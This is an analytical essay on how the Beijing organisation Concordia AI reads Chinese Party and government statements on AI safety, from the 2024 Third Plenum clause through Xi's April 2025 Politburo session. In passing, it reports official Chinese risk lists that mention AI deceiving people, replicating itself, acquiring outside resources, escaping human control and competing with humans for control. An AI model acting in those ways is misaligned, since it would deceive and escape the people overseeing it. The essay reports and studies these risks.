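# How Concordia AI reads Chinese leaders' statements on AI safety

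## Concordia AI and the documents it reads

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence. Its work includes following what the leaders of China's ruling Communist Party say about the dangers of AI and explaining it in English to readers abroad. The leaders seldom discuss the subject at length, so the evidence is usually a sentence or two in a resolution, a speech or the official summary of a closed meeting. People outside China disagree about what such sentences show. They could express a real fear of dangerous AI, or they could be about political control of what AI systems tell the public, China's standing among other countries, or the race with the United States.

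Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, covers only "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and narrow systems for dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The risks include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control (失控), in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct it.

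### The organisation and its interests

Brian Tse founded Concordia and is its chief executive. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI governance, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). An older profile, GovAI's *Brian Tse*, uses the organisation's earlier name, Concordia Consulting.

Concordia AI started its newsletter, "AI Safety in China", in 2023. *AI Safety in China #1* promised to cover China's diplomacy, domestic rules and technical research about every two weeks. The newsletter had reached number 31 by the end of October 2026, which is closer to one issue a month. Concordia AI also publishes longer reports called "State of AI Safety in China". It released one of about 160 pages in October 2023, a set of 107 slides in May 2024, and most recently an edition with an interactive website in July 2026. It also keeps a running database of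 Chinese AI governance documents, and a record of earlier wording is needed to show that a phrase is new.

Concordia AI states that it is "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group". On the same slide, it discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says they were unrelated to the report. It also holds the post of deputy chief expert on a safety committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. It runs its own forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual Shanghai gathering that the central government backs. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes joint work between Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

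Concordia aims to promote international cooperation on AI safety, and Ng, who co-wrote the 2024 report, also manages its dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and unofficial diplomatic dialogues, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. On Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng presented the research as a response to influential people who said China does not care about AI risks. Tse called that view "flawed logic" in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, an opinion piece for the American magazine Time.

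Concordia's readings may therefore be somewhat biased. It wants China and the West to cooperate, which gives it a reason to find that Chinese leaders care about safety, and it works in Beijing, which gives it a reason to be polite about them. But it has also published unflattering conclusions, including the one at the end of this section. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, also found that concern about safety was gaining some traction in top policy circles by August 2024, though major questions remained about what that concern covered. Any bias probably affects what Concordia infers from a phrase more than how it reports the phrase.

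### Which texts carry weight

Concordia reads Chinese political documents according to their rank. The highest are the resolutions of the Central Committee, a Party body of about 200 full members that meets once or twice a year to set the country's direction. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) counted them among the most authoritative signs of the leadership's thinking. The resolutions also assign work. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* notes that the July 2024 resolution contains 300 reform measures with a deadline of 2029.

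A resolution may devote only half a sentence to AI safety. Officials and Concordia both consult the study guide that the Party issues with the resolution to learn what that half-sentence means. The guide has much of the resolution's authority because of who edits it. Ng pointed out that Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, co-edited the 2024 guide.

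A Politburo study session is a looser signal. The Politburo, China's top two dozen officials, invites an expert to lecture on a subject, and Xi then speaks. The public sees only a readout, an official summary from the state news agency Xinhua. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* calls these sessions "important signals of top political priorities", which seems right. Officials learn from a readout what to take seriously, but it does not usually set deadlines. The Politburo held a session on AI in 2018 and did not hold another until 2025.

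Five-Year Plans bind officials more tightly than leaders' statements do. The Central Committee adopts recommendations, the government drafts the plan, the national legislature approves it, and ministries and provinces then write their own plans to match.

The authority of a leader's speech depends almost entirely on the speaker and the setting. A document that Xi announces to a hall of foreign heads of state carries more authority than the premier's answer to a question from the chair, though both have a foreign audience and so a diplomatic purpose. Ministers' essays rank below both. They give one ministry's position, often in a Party journal, and are most useful for the reasoning that readouts leave out.

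Regulators' standards have the lowest political rank but affect companies most directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, requires providers of chatbots and image generators to assess and register their systems. The assessments largely follow a February 2024 document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260's standards are officially voluntary, but a company that ignores this one will struggle to register. Companies had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The TC260 document also lists deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but Ng noted that it lacks concrete tests for them. Without such tests, a leader's warning changes little in what companies have to do.

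### How Concordia reads a text

Most policy items in the newsletter have "Background" and "Implications" sections. The background section gives the event, the speaker and the wording, often with links to the Chinese and English texts. The implications section gives Concordia's inferences, mostly with cautious verbs such as "could reflect" or "suggests". Separating the two is good practice because a reader who distrusts the inferences can still use the background.

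Concordia AI's analysts compare new wording with older documents. They compared the readout of the April 2025 study session with the statements from the 2018 session and with the 2024 resolution, and judged the readout one of the most specific texts yet about safety mechanisms. They also looked for phrases the government was using for the first time, and found that it had never before written of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in relation to AI. Official English translations can also help, and Concordia AI noted that in 2024 the Party's translators chose "safety" for AI, where the translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security".

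Concordia AI also considers the context of leaders' statements, including state media coverage, the choice of lecturer, and how little some readouts say about AI. In *AI Safety in China #25*, from February 2026, its analysts noted a mention of loss of control in state media after a leadership study session. In April 2025 the Politburo heard from Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert who has rarely discussed large models in public, and Concordia concluded that the leaders had a broader subject in mind than the latest general-purpose systems. The readouts from a 2025 internet conference barely mention AI, and in *AI Safety in China #24* the analysts inferred that the talk of frontier risk there came more from experts than from top leaders.

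Concordia AI then waits for somebody to act. Action is the strongest evidence its method produces, but it also takes the longest to appear. *AI Safety in China #19*, from early 2025, reported that government plans for public safety and emergencies included AI safety. *AI Safety in China #26*, about a year later, reported that the main standards body had set up a working group on AI safety.

The weak point is inferring what officials believe from the words they use. Party drafters choose words carefully, but they also repeat slogans, which are poor evidence of what anyone fears. In April 2025 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that technologies must be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI read this as a sign of concern about loss of control, though it called the phrase a "well-known slogan" and, elsewhere in the same issue, said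 it was not new. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" has also long described technology that foreigners cannot cut off or tamper with. Chen also complains in his essay that advanced nations maliciously block latecomers, which fits that meaning at least as well.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) makes this harder because it covers both "safety" and "security". For example, the sentence 要确保人工智能安全 can mean "We must ensure that AI is safe", a call to stop AI systems from harming people. It can equally mean "We must ensure the security of AI", a call to keep attackers out of the systems. Only context can show which is meant, and a readout often provides very little.

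Concordia AI uses "safety" to mean protection against the broad harms that AI systems could cause through accidents or misuse, and "security" to mean protection of the AI systems themselves against attack and compromise. Where the Chinese doesn't specify which is meant, it writes "AI safety/security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses the same double form in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

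A third sense of *anquan* may matter more than either of these for judging China's leaders. Chinese regulators also speak of "content security", which means keeping forbidden or harmful material out of a model's output. In October 2023 TC260 published a draft of "basic security requirements" for generative AI, with *anquan* in the title. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, the draft has 31 items in five categories, the first of which is content that violates core socialist values. Testers would check 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96% had to pass. They would also put 1,000 test questions to the model, and 90% of its answers had to pass. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean only content security.

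### What the leaders had said by mid-2024

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo first mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI far more general and powerful than the systems of the time, in a statement from a regular quarterly meeting on the economy. It said China should pay attention to the development of AGI and build an ecosystem for innovation, but also "take risk prevention into account". It did not define the risk. In *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, Jiang and Feng discuss the remark alongside the CAC's draft rules from the same month, which required a security assessment of generative AI to keep out material on regime subversion, violence and pornography.

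At the end of May the National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, called for work to protect political security and improve the "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) quotes this wording from Xinhua. The commission also wanted the country ready for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". That phrase referred to national security as a whole, although out of context it sounds like a reference to an AI catastrophe. The text mentions AI most closely alongside political security. Of all the early statements, this one gives the least support for reading them as being about frontier risk.

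Chinese diplomats spoke more plainly. At the UN Security Council in the summer of 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Concordia AI read this as showing an awareness of extreme risks, but added that it remained to be seen whether the government was willing to act on them.

In October such language reached the highest level when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for China's partners in infrastructure and trade. The document calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", supports testing according to levels of risk, and urges countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. It also deals at length with national sovereignty, the equal right of all countries to develop AI, and a bigger voice for developing countries,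 and it proposes the UN as the place to discuss these issues. Concordia AI called it China's most comprehensive document so far on international AI governance and took Xi's involvement as a sign of its importance. The sentence on human control is clear enough, but the document is mainly about China's position in world politics.

Premier Li Qiang said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that humans must control machines and not the other way round. Caixin Global's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) reported that he also called for a red line that nobody crosses in developing AI, to ensure that the technology benefits society. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9* gave a restrained reading, noting that Li was answering a question and revealed no new policies. The Shanghai expert committees he praised dated from 2019 and 2022; Li had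 led the city from 2017 to 2022. Concordia AI's paraphrase was stronger by May, when its spring report said Li had discussed red lines that AI must not cross "in order to avoid existential risks". Its January summary did not mention that purpose.

Concordia's overall judgements in these years were more reserved than that slip might suggest. In the executive summary of its 2023 report, reproduced in a forum post titled *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Concordia credits the government with an interest in human control and in preventing misuse by extremists. It also describes powerful domestic tools, such as the algorithm registry and security reviews, that regulators were not using against frontier risks but could.

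The spring 2024 report has more on the leaders themselves. In March, the government's annual work report announced an "AI+" programme to apply AI across the economy but did not mention AGI or large models. Li visited AI laboratories at about the same time, and Concordia found one brief reference to safety in the public materials on those visits, on a presentation slide. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did speak of human control again in an interview. But the Minister of Science and Technology, Yin Hejun, wrote in a magazine under the CAC that AI was the "new focus of global great power competition" and that "development is the greatest security", while also supporting AI ethics and international cooperation. Concordia AI concluded that the leaders were pushing for both faster development and stronger safety/security, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues".

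## The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight, July 2024 to March 2025

Two months after that report, the Central Committee put AI safety into a resolution at its Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years that usually deals with economic reform. The committee adopted the resolution on 18 July 2024, and Xinhua published it three days later as *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024).

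### The clause and its neighbours

The clause on AI safety is only twelve characters, 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English text of the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024) translates it as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". "Oversight" is slightly weaker than 监管, which covers both regulation and supervision. Sheehan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), suggests the more literal "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

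The clause comes at the end of item 51 of 60, in the part of the resolution on national security. Item 51 is about "public security governance" and covers emergency response and disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety and biosecurity, and finally, in a single sentence, cybersecurity and AI. Most of these are dangers that can kill many people. But the next item is about keeping order in local communities, including handling public complaints and cracking down on organised crime, so the context is not only disasters.

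The resolution addresses generative AI separately, in a passage on cyberspace and online public opinion. There the Central Committee promises to 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制, or "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". ChinaTalk counted four mentions of AI in the resolution. The other two concern AI as a growth industry and cooperation with Belt and Road countries.

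The verbs also differ. For generative AI, the drafters wrote 完善 ("improve"), which is used for something that exists, and China already had chatbot rules by then. For AI safety, they wrote 建立 ("establish"), which would be an odd choice if they had meant those rules. This is a small point, but the wording provides little other evidence because the clause doesn't specify a risk, ministry or method.

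The Party's top leaders were already worried about AI before the plenum turned that concern into a task with a deadline. After the Party's security meeting in May 2023, the Beijing Youth Daily, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, reported a need to "assess the potential risks, take precautions" and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

### Concordia's reading

Concordia AI devoted a post that summer to what the leadership meant by the clause, and also translated an official explanation. In a talk published in October, Ng called the clause "one of the strongest public signals we've seen" that the top of the Chinese system is concerned about AI safety. Ng cited the clause's placement alongside topics such as biological security and natural disasters, and the study guide that Xi co-edited.

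According to Concordia AI, the guide expands on those twelve characters considerably, ruling out sacrificing safety for development and urging "forward-looking prevention and constraint-based guidance". The science minister had put development first only a few months earlier, so the guide is at least a change of tone. Ng also found that it refers approvingly to the EU's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. The references to the summits are probably the best evidence that the guide's editors were concerned with more than censorship, because the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about frontier risks, not political content.

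The resolution's wording supports Concordia's point about the translators' choice of "safety". The word *anquan* occurs twice in the sentence on cybersecurity and AI, and the translators evidently saw a difference, since they wrote "cybersecurity" for the first and "the safety of artificial intelligence" for the second. But they were writing for foreigners, who by 2024 expected to read about "AI safety", while the officials who have to carry out the clause work from the Chinese.

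Ng spoke of concern about "AI safety" but did not say that the clause was about frontier risks in particular. Ng added that it was "to be seen" how the directive would be implemented. The text seems to support little beyond this.

### How other analysts read it

In an online thread that ChinaTalk quoted, Sheehan called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that the top leadership was concerned about AI safety and intended to act. The Carnegie paper, which followed in late August, was more careful. Based on where the clause appears in the resolution, it argued that the Party meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. It also said "with confidence" that the clause was not about AI-generated content, because the resolution covers that separately.

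The first inference looks right. The second probably is too, though "with confidence" is a bit strong. The Party puts public security next to community-level order, so it could easily count a panic over fake news as a threat to public safety.

Sheehan then found mixed signals in what the Party published to explain the resolution. An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but did not refer explicitly to frontier risks. An opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer to doing so, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. However, an opinion piece carries less weight than an official explainer.

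Another guide, compiled by teams at two Party publishing houses, gives a reason for caution. In the excerpts CSIS translated as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, the answer on national security lists sixteen fields, from politics and the military to the deep sea and biology. AI is not one of them, although "networks" or "science and technology" could include it. An answer about productivity does mention AI, as one of the technologies driving industrial change.

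Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a client note published a day after the resolution's release, gave the most sceptical reading. Hutong argued that Beijing still saw AI governance through a "content-centric lens", because the success of China's elaborate system for policing the internet had led regulators to rely on the same approach for AI. The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI retained elements of its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Hutong's analysts also thought that, given the Party's long history of regulating public discourse, officials could imagine the political damage from an unpredictable chatbot more readily than other dangers.

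Hutong based its reading of the resolution on the sentence about generative AI and did not discuss the safety clause, which leaves out half the evidence. But its reading describes well what regulators were doing to companies in 2024. A company had to give regulators access to a chatbot before release and get approval from both the provincial and the national office. The tests mostly covered political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

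China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) fell in between. In it, Alex Colville wrote that the resolution showed AI safety moving rapidly up the Party's agenda, but presented the oversight system as a way of managing generative AI. The Central Committee did not make that link, and put the two measures in different parts of the resolution. Colville was more accurate in expecting the first attempt at a system to come from the internet regulator, the CAC, because a committee under the CAC did produce it.

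Chinese specialists who wrote about the clause interpreted it broadly. In December 2024 an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, cited the clause as a reason AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years". According to Concordia AI's summary, the dangers listed in the essay range from deepfakes and cyberattacks to scientific innovations that trigger catastrophes, and include China developing AI more slowly than other countries. The essay did not explicitly address loss of control.

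Zhang and Li (2025), who work on industrial economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* that an oversight system would spur new economic growth as well as reduce risk. Their English title uses "Security" where the Party's translators used "safety".

### The regulator's first steps

On 12 August 2024, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen gave an early account of implementation in a Xinhua interview about what the plenum meant for cyberspace. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* lists his points on AI, which began with developing China's own large models and computing power. He then turned to applications, and after those to safety, in the form of standards for testing and emergency response. The misuse he wanted to prevent was leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual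 property. He did not mention frontier risk, which suggests that the head of the main regulator did not think it was urgent.

Four weeks later TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which takes a much wider view. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology (in models and algorithms, data, and AI systems) and those that come from its use (to cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics). The committee included the risk that AI could help people with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources, reproduce itself, become self-aware and try "to compete with humans for control".

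That sentence is unusually blunt for a body under the Chinese internet regulator. Colville noted, though, that it comes as a "final flourish" at the end of a long list. The list also includes racial and gender discrimination, leaks of state secrets, threats to "ideological security", and other countries' "malicious" blocking of AI supply chains. The committee even worried that AI could upset traditional ideas about employment, childbirth and education. Readers can therefore use the framework to support an emphasis on frontier safety, political control or competition with the United States.

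The countermeasures in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* are a better guide to priorities than its list of risks. Concordia found that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". The committee did recommend research on explainable AI, sharing information about safety incidents, and international work on standards, all of which could help with frontier risks among other things. The framework also divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users, and provides for adjusting the measures as risks change. But it is not binding, and Colville called it a roadmap, or even a "wishlist".

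There are two other reasons not to treat the framework as the plenum's oversight system. TC260 issued it to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so work on it may well have begun before the plenum met. The committee was also less bold in the documents that companies have to follow more closely. Ng noted that when the committee began turning its February 2024 document on security assessments into a national standard, the first draft did not specify the long-term risks that the original had mentioned. The CAC's next step, five days after the framework, was to issue draft content rules on labelling AI-generated text, images and video.

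The journal *China Information Security*, which a government cybersecurity centre oversees, ran four commentaries on the framework. Experts from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted the warnings of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In January 2025 TC260 followed up with a draft map of 24 existing and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control. One was a guide to building "guardrails", though Concordia could not tell whether anybody was working on it.

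### The AI law

A national AI law would have been the most obvious way to set up an oversight system. The government had announced plans for one in June 2023, and two groups of scholars wrote their own drafts. Ng reported that both drafts had provisions relevant to frontier safety, with special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. In May 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, still listed the law as "under preparation" for submission to the legislature.

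Progress toward a general AI law then slowed. In July 2024, the month of the plenum, an official of the legislature signalled a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and making smaller changes. A Party conference on legal affairs in January 2025 discussed filling legislative gaps in areas including AI. But by March the legislature's leadership promised only to "strengthen legislative research", and Concordia concluded that a general AI law "appears distant".

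A government that is reluctant to legislate may still care about safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has not rushed into new binding laws since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence by regularly updating the framework. Concordia AI was writing about version 3.0 of the framework by September 2026. Frameworks are quicker to change than laws, which is useful when the technology moves this fast, but companies can ignore them.

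### Davos and Paris

On 21 January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding belongs to the seven-member Standing Committee and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. According to Hutong, he had also been one of three vice chairs, under Xi, of the group that drafted the plenum resolution, a group that did not include Premier Li Qiang. Ding was therefore better placed than most officials to know what the clause meant.

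Ding compared safety to the brakes on a car, saying that without working brakes "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence". He called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely and serious danger that people neglect, and said China would not take part in "reckless" competition. He praised the UN's record on nuclear and biological governance and wanted the UN to be at the centre of AI governance too.

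Concordia saw "a heightened sense of concern" in the speech. Its analysts observed that top officials seldom call anything a grey rhino, and that when they had used the phrase about finance, concrete government action tended to go with it. The point about the phrase is fair, but this speech applied it to competition between countries, not to AI systems escaping control. A government under American export controls on chips has good reason to say that competition has gone too far, and Concordia acknowledged that the remarks fitted China's usual criticism of those controls. The speech's comparison of safety to brakes is more interesting because it presents safety as a way to move faster, which a leader can sincerely believe while still wanting to develop AI very quickly.

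The following month Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the AI summit in Paris as Xi's special representative, whereas China had sent only a vice minister to the Bletchley summit. At a side event in Paris, leading Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Sheehan had suggested in August that creating a new institution of this kind would be an even stronger signal than giving existing laboratories more powers. The Carnegie Endowment later called the association a significant victory for the Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but treated its influence within China as untested. The association claimed government backing, but no official had publicly endorsed it when Concordia reported on the launch.

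### Emergency planning and Concordia's forecast

The clearest follow-ups to the clause came in the last week of February 2025. On February 25, the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. The plan lists AI safety among the risks officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session on "constructing a safer China", where Xi spoke of AI safety as part of national security. The session placed AI safety under public security, along with disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and called for "preemptive prevention".

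This list places AI safety beside almost the same topics as item 51 did, which strengthens the case that the drafters grouped them on purpose in item 51. Governments do not usually plan for politically unacceptable chatbot answers in the same list as animal epidemics. But it is only a list, and Concordia, which saw a "steady integration" of the plenum directive into public safety planning, noted that detailed measures for frontier safety had yet to appear. The government's annual work report in March did not address AI safety, although it had new references to large models and robotics. The state planning commission's report, however, mentioned for the first time building safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

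In its review of 2024, published in January 2025, Concordia had predicted that the plenum's clause "will certainly be implemented", but said the specific steps "remain unclear". The prediction was fairly safe, because the deadline was 2029 and the clause was so broad that almost any new standard would count towards it. Concordia was less sure whether implementation would bring the AI law closer or change which institutions were in charge. By the end of March the law was further away, and the new association in Paris still had no clear mandate in China.

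## From the April 2025 Politburo session to the Five-Year Plan of March 2026

When Xi spoke about AI at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, the plenum's clause had led to little beyond a voluntary framework and a place in emergency planning. The session's topic was the development and supervision of AI, with development named first.

### What Xi said

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated Xinhua's summary in full as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Six paragraphs report Xi's speech, and one of them is about risks.

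Xi began by calling AI a strategic technology and telling officials to face up to the gaps in China's position. He wanted breakthroughs in basic research, high-end chips and foundational software. He then discussed data, computing power and the use of AI to upgrade traditional industries. Next came government support, including tax policy, procurement and AI education at every stage of schooling. He ended with international cooperation, mainly help for developing countries. Xinhua's headline mentions self-reliance, applications and "orderly" development, but not risk.

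In the two-sentence paragraph on risks, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. He told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and to build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. Where the English repeats "unprecedented", the Chinese text uses 前所未有 ("never existed before") for the opportunities and 前所未遇 ("never encountered before") for the risks (Guiyang Evening News, 2025). The different wording fits a warning about unfamiliar dangers, though the drafter may just have been avoiding repetition.

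Xi's speech uses "controllable" (可控) in both senses. He wanted chips and software to be 自主可控. The editor of DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the session from a Stanford University project, takes this to mean free from foreign interference. In the paragraph on risks, the word more naturally means that people can control the AI, but Xi did not say which people or what might go wrong.

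Ten days earlier, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay in *Qiushi* that has the same ambiguity. He wrote mainly about threats such as espionage, terrorism and Taiwan independence. AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change, according to Concordia AI. He called its development "explosive", said that new technologies could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, and asked for stronger risk assessment. The essay is not binding. Reshaping civilisation is a large enough danger to count as a frontier risk, but Chen did not explain how AI would do it.

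### How new the warning was

Concordia's analysts thought that standards or regulations might come sooner, because the safety passage was so specific and its talk of "unprecedented" risks was new. They also found that the government had never before called AI a "global public good". But they said that the speech's main themes were old, and that the summary avoided any specific reference to generative AI or AGI.

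The "public good" phrase is weaker evidence than it looks. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, comparing the 2018 and 2025 sessions, pointed out that Xi had said "international" (国际) public good, which Xinhua's English service mistranslated. The contributor also noted that Xi was talking about the benefits of AI. An earlier report led by Xue Lan, a policy expert at Tsinghua University, had called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that every country gains when one of them reduces the dangers. Xi's sentence is in a passage about helping developing countries, and reads more like an offer of Chinese technology.

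In the DigiChina forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment relied on the "global" version to argue that Xi had borrowed it from international statements on AI safety, including one that Chinese and foreign scientists signed in Venice in 2024. Singer also argued that "unprecedented" was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, an argument that does not depend on the translation. Singer expected "imminent regulatory action".

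Helen Toner of CSET was struck instead by how consistent the speech was with earlier Party messages, "despite the many changes in the underlying technology". She found nothing in it about large language models, reasoning models or agents, and cited Concordia on the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, who works on computer vision. But she added that this was only a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking, and that its regulators were clearly aware of generative AI.

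Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia also contributed, and were more cautious than their own newsletter. They noted that a full paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But they traced "safe, reliable, and controllable" to the 2018 session, and found mechanisms similar to Xi's in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the emergency plan of February 2025. They doubted that the speech would speed up rule-making much, because the standards bodies already had detailed workplans. They called it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the session had covered frontier risks. They concluded that Xi had amplified China's position on AI safety without redirecting it, which seems about right.

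The other four contributors did not discuss the "unprecedented" risks at all:

- Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls, and summed up the leadership's attitude as "game on for AI supremacy".
- Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China believed it could win through wide adoption of AI and did not need to race to AGI.
- Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute judged that officials would tacitly accept AGI as long as it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms.
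- Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, saw the same economic and geopolitical pressures that other governments face.

Since five of the six paragraphs are about other things, this is a fair reflection of Xi's priorities.

### Where the wording came from

The speech would be better evidence of concern about frontier AI if Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophic risks had influenced it. ChinaTalk's contributor thought their ideas were "finding resonance at the very top", citing a document from the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris two months earlier. The document proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also suggests that the association's experts "may be influencing" the leadership,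 and adds that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

The shared vocabulary does not prove much. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are ordinary terms in emergency management, and officials had just added AI to the national emergency plan. But the two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Xue Lan, one of the association's leading experts, chaired the government advisory body that issued the 2021 ethics guidelines, and he lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. The safety experts could therefore have shaped the wording years before the association existed.

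The choice of lecturer is also ambiguous. ChinaTalk's contributor wrote that the Party manages these lectures closely. One professor said that preparing for a 2013 session took more than three months, and there can be three dress rehearsals. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword in earlier years, and Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI.

At WAIC in July 2025, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia knew of no earlier public remarks by him on frontier safety. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April or come to this view later. Either way, his background in computer vision is no longer a strong reason to think that the session did not cover such risks.

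### What officials did next

ChinaTalk's contributor noted that study sessions usually confirm a policy and only sometimes start one. After a 2019 session on blockchain, the industry ministry took until 2021 to issue guidance quoting it. So a slow response to the April speech would not show that officials were ignoring it.

On the day of the session, the national standards administration released three final standards on generative AI after about a year of preparation. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), companies have to follow them in practice. These were the rules with the most force in this period, but they left out frontier risks. The drafters kept the 31 risks from the earlier draft and did not restore the long-term risks that TC260 had listed in February 2024. They also cut the share of data annotation that companies must devote to security from 30% to 3%,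 while adding a minimum of 200 examples for each risk.

In May the cabinet and the legislature published their legislative plans for the year. Xi had just asked for faster work on AI laws, but the cabinet no longer promised a draft AI law and mentioned only "advancing legislative work" for the healthy development of AI. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, argued in the Party press that the approach was evolving, not stalling. Zhang expected small, targeted rules first, such as changes to the road traffic law for assisted driving, and a comprehensive law eventually. Concordia largely accepted Zhang's view. The plans guide legislators but put no duties on companies, and they do not mention frontier risks.

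A white paper on national security, also from May, listed AI among more than 20 fields of security. It called for AI safety oversight and evaluation systems and for faster legislation, but did not name particular AI risks. The paper is a policy statement and does not bind companies.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest had called July's WAIC an "early litmus test" of how seriously top leaders took frontier safety. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, said that humanity should always control AI, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The government did not publish the full text of his speech. Concordia's staff, who attended, judged the official summary very similar to his speech of the year before. The conference also released an action plan with 13 proposals, including shared safety testing, exchange of information about threats, and emergency response, but nobody was responsible for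 carrying them out. Neither the speech nor the plan is binding. Li's remark on human control touches on frontier risk, but only in the general terms that Chinese leaders had used since 2023.

Less senior speakers were more specific than the premier, and the experts did better on the litmus test. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An official from the state planning commission publicly confirmed for the first time that the government supported the China AI Safety and Development Association. Five more companies joined a set of voluntary safety commitments, bringing the total to 22. The new version of the commitments includes a promise to prevent risks in unspecified "frontier fields".

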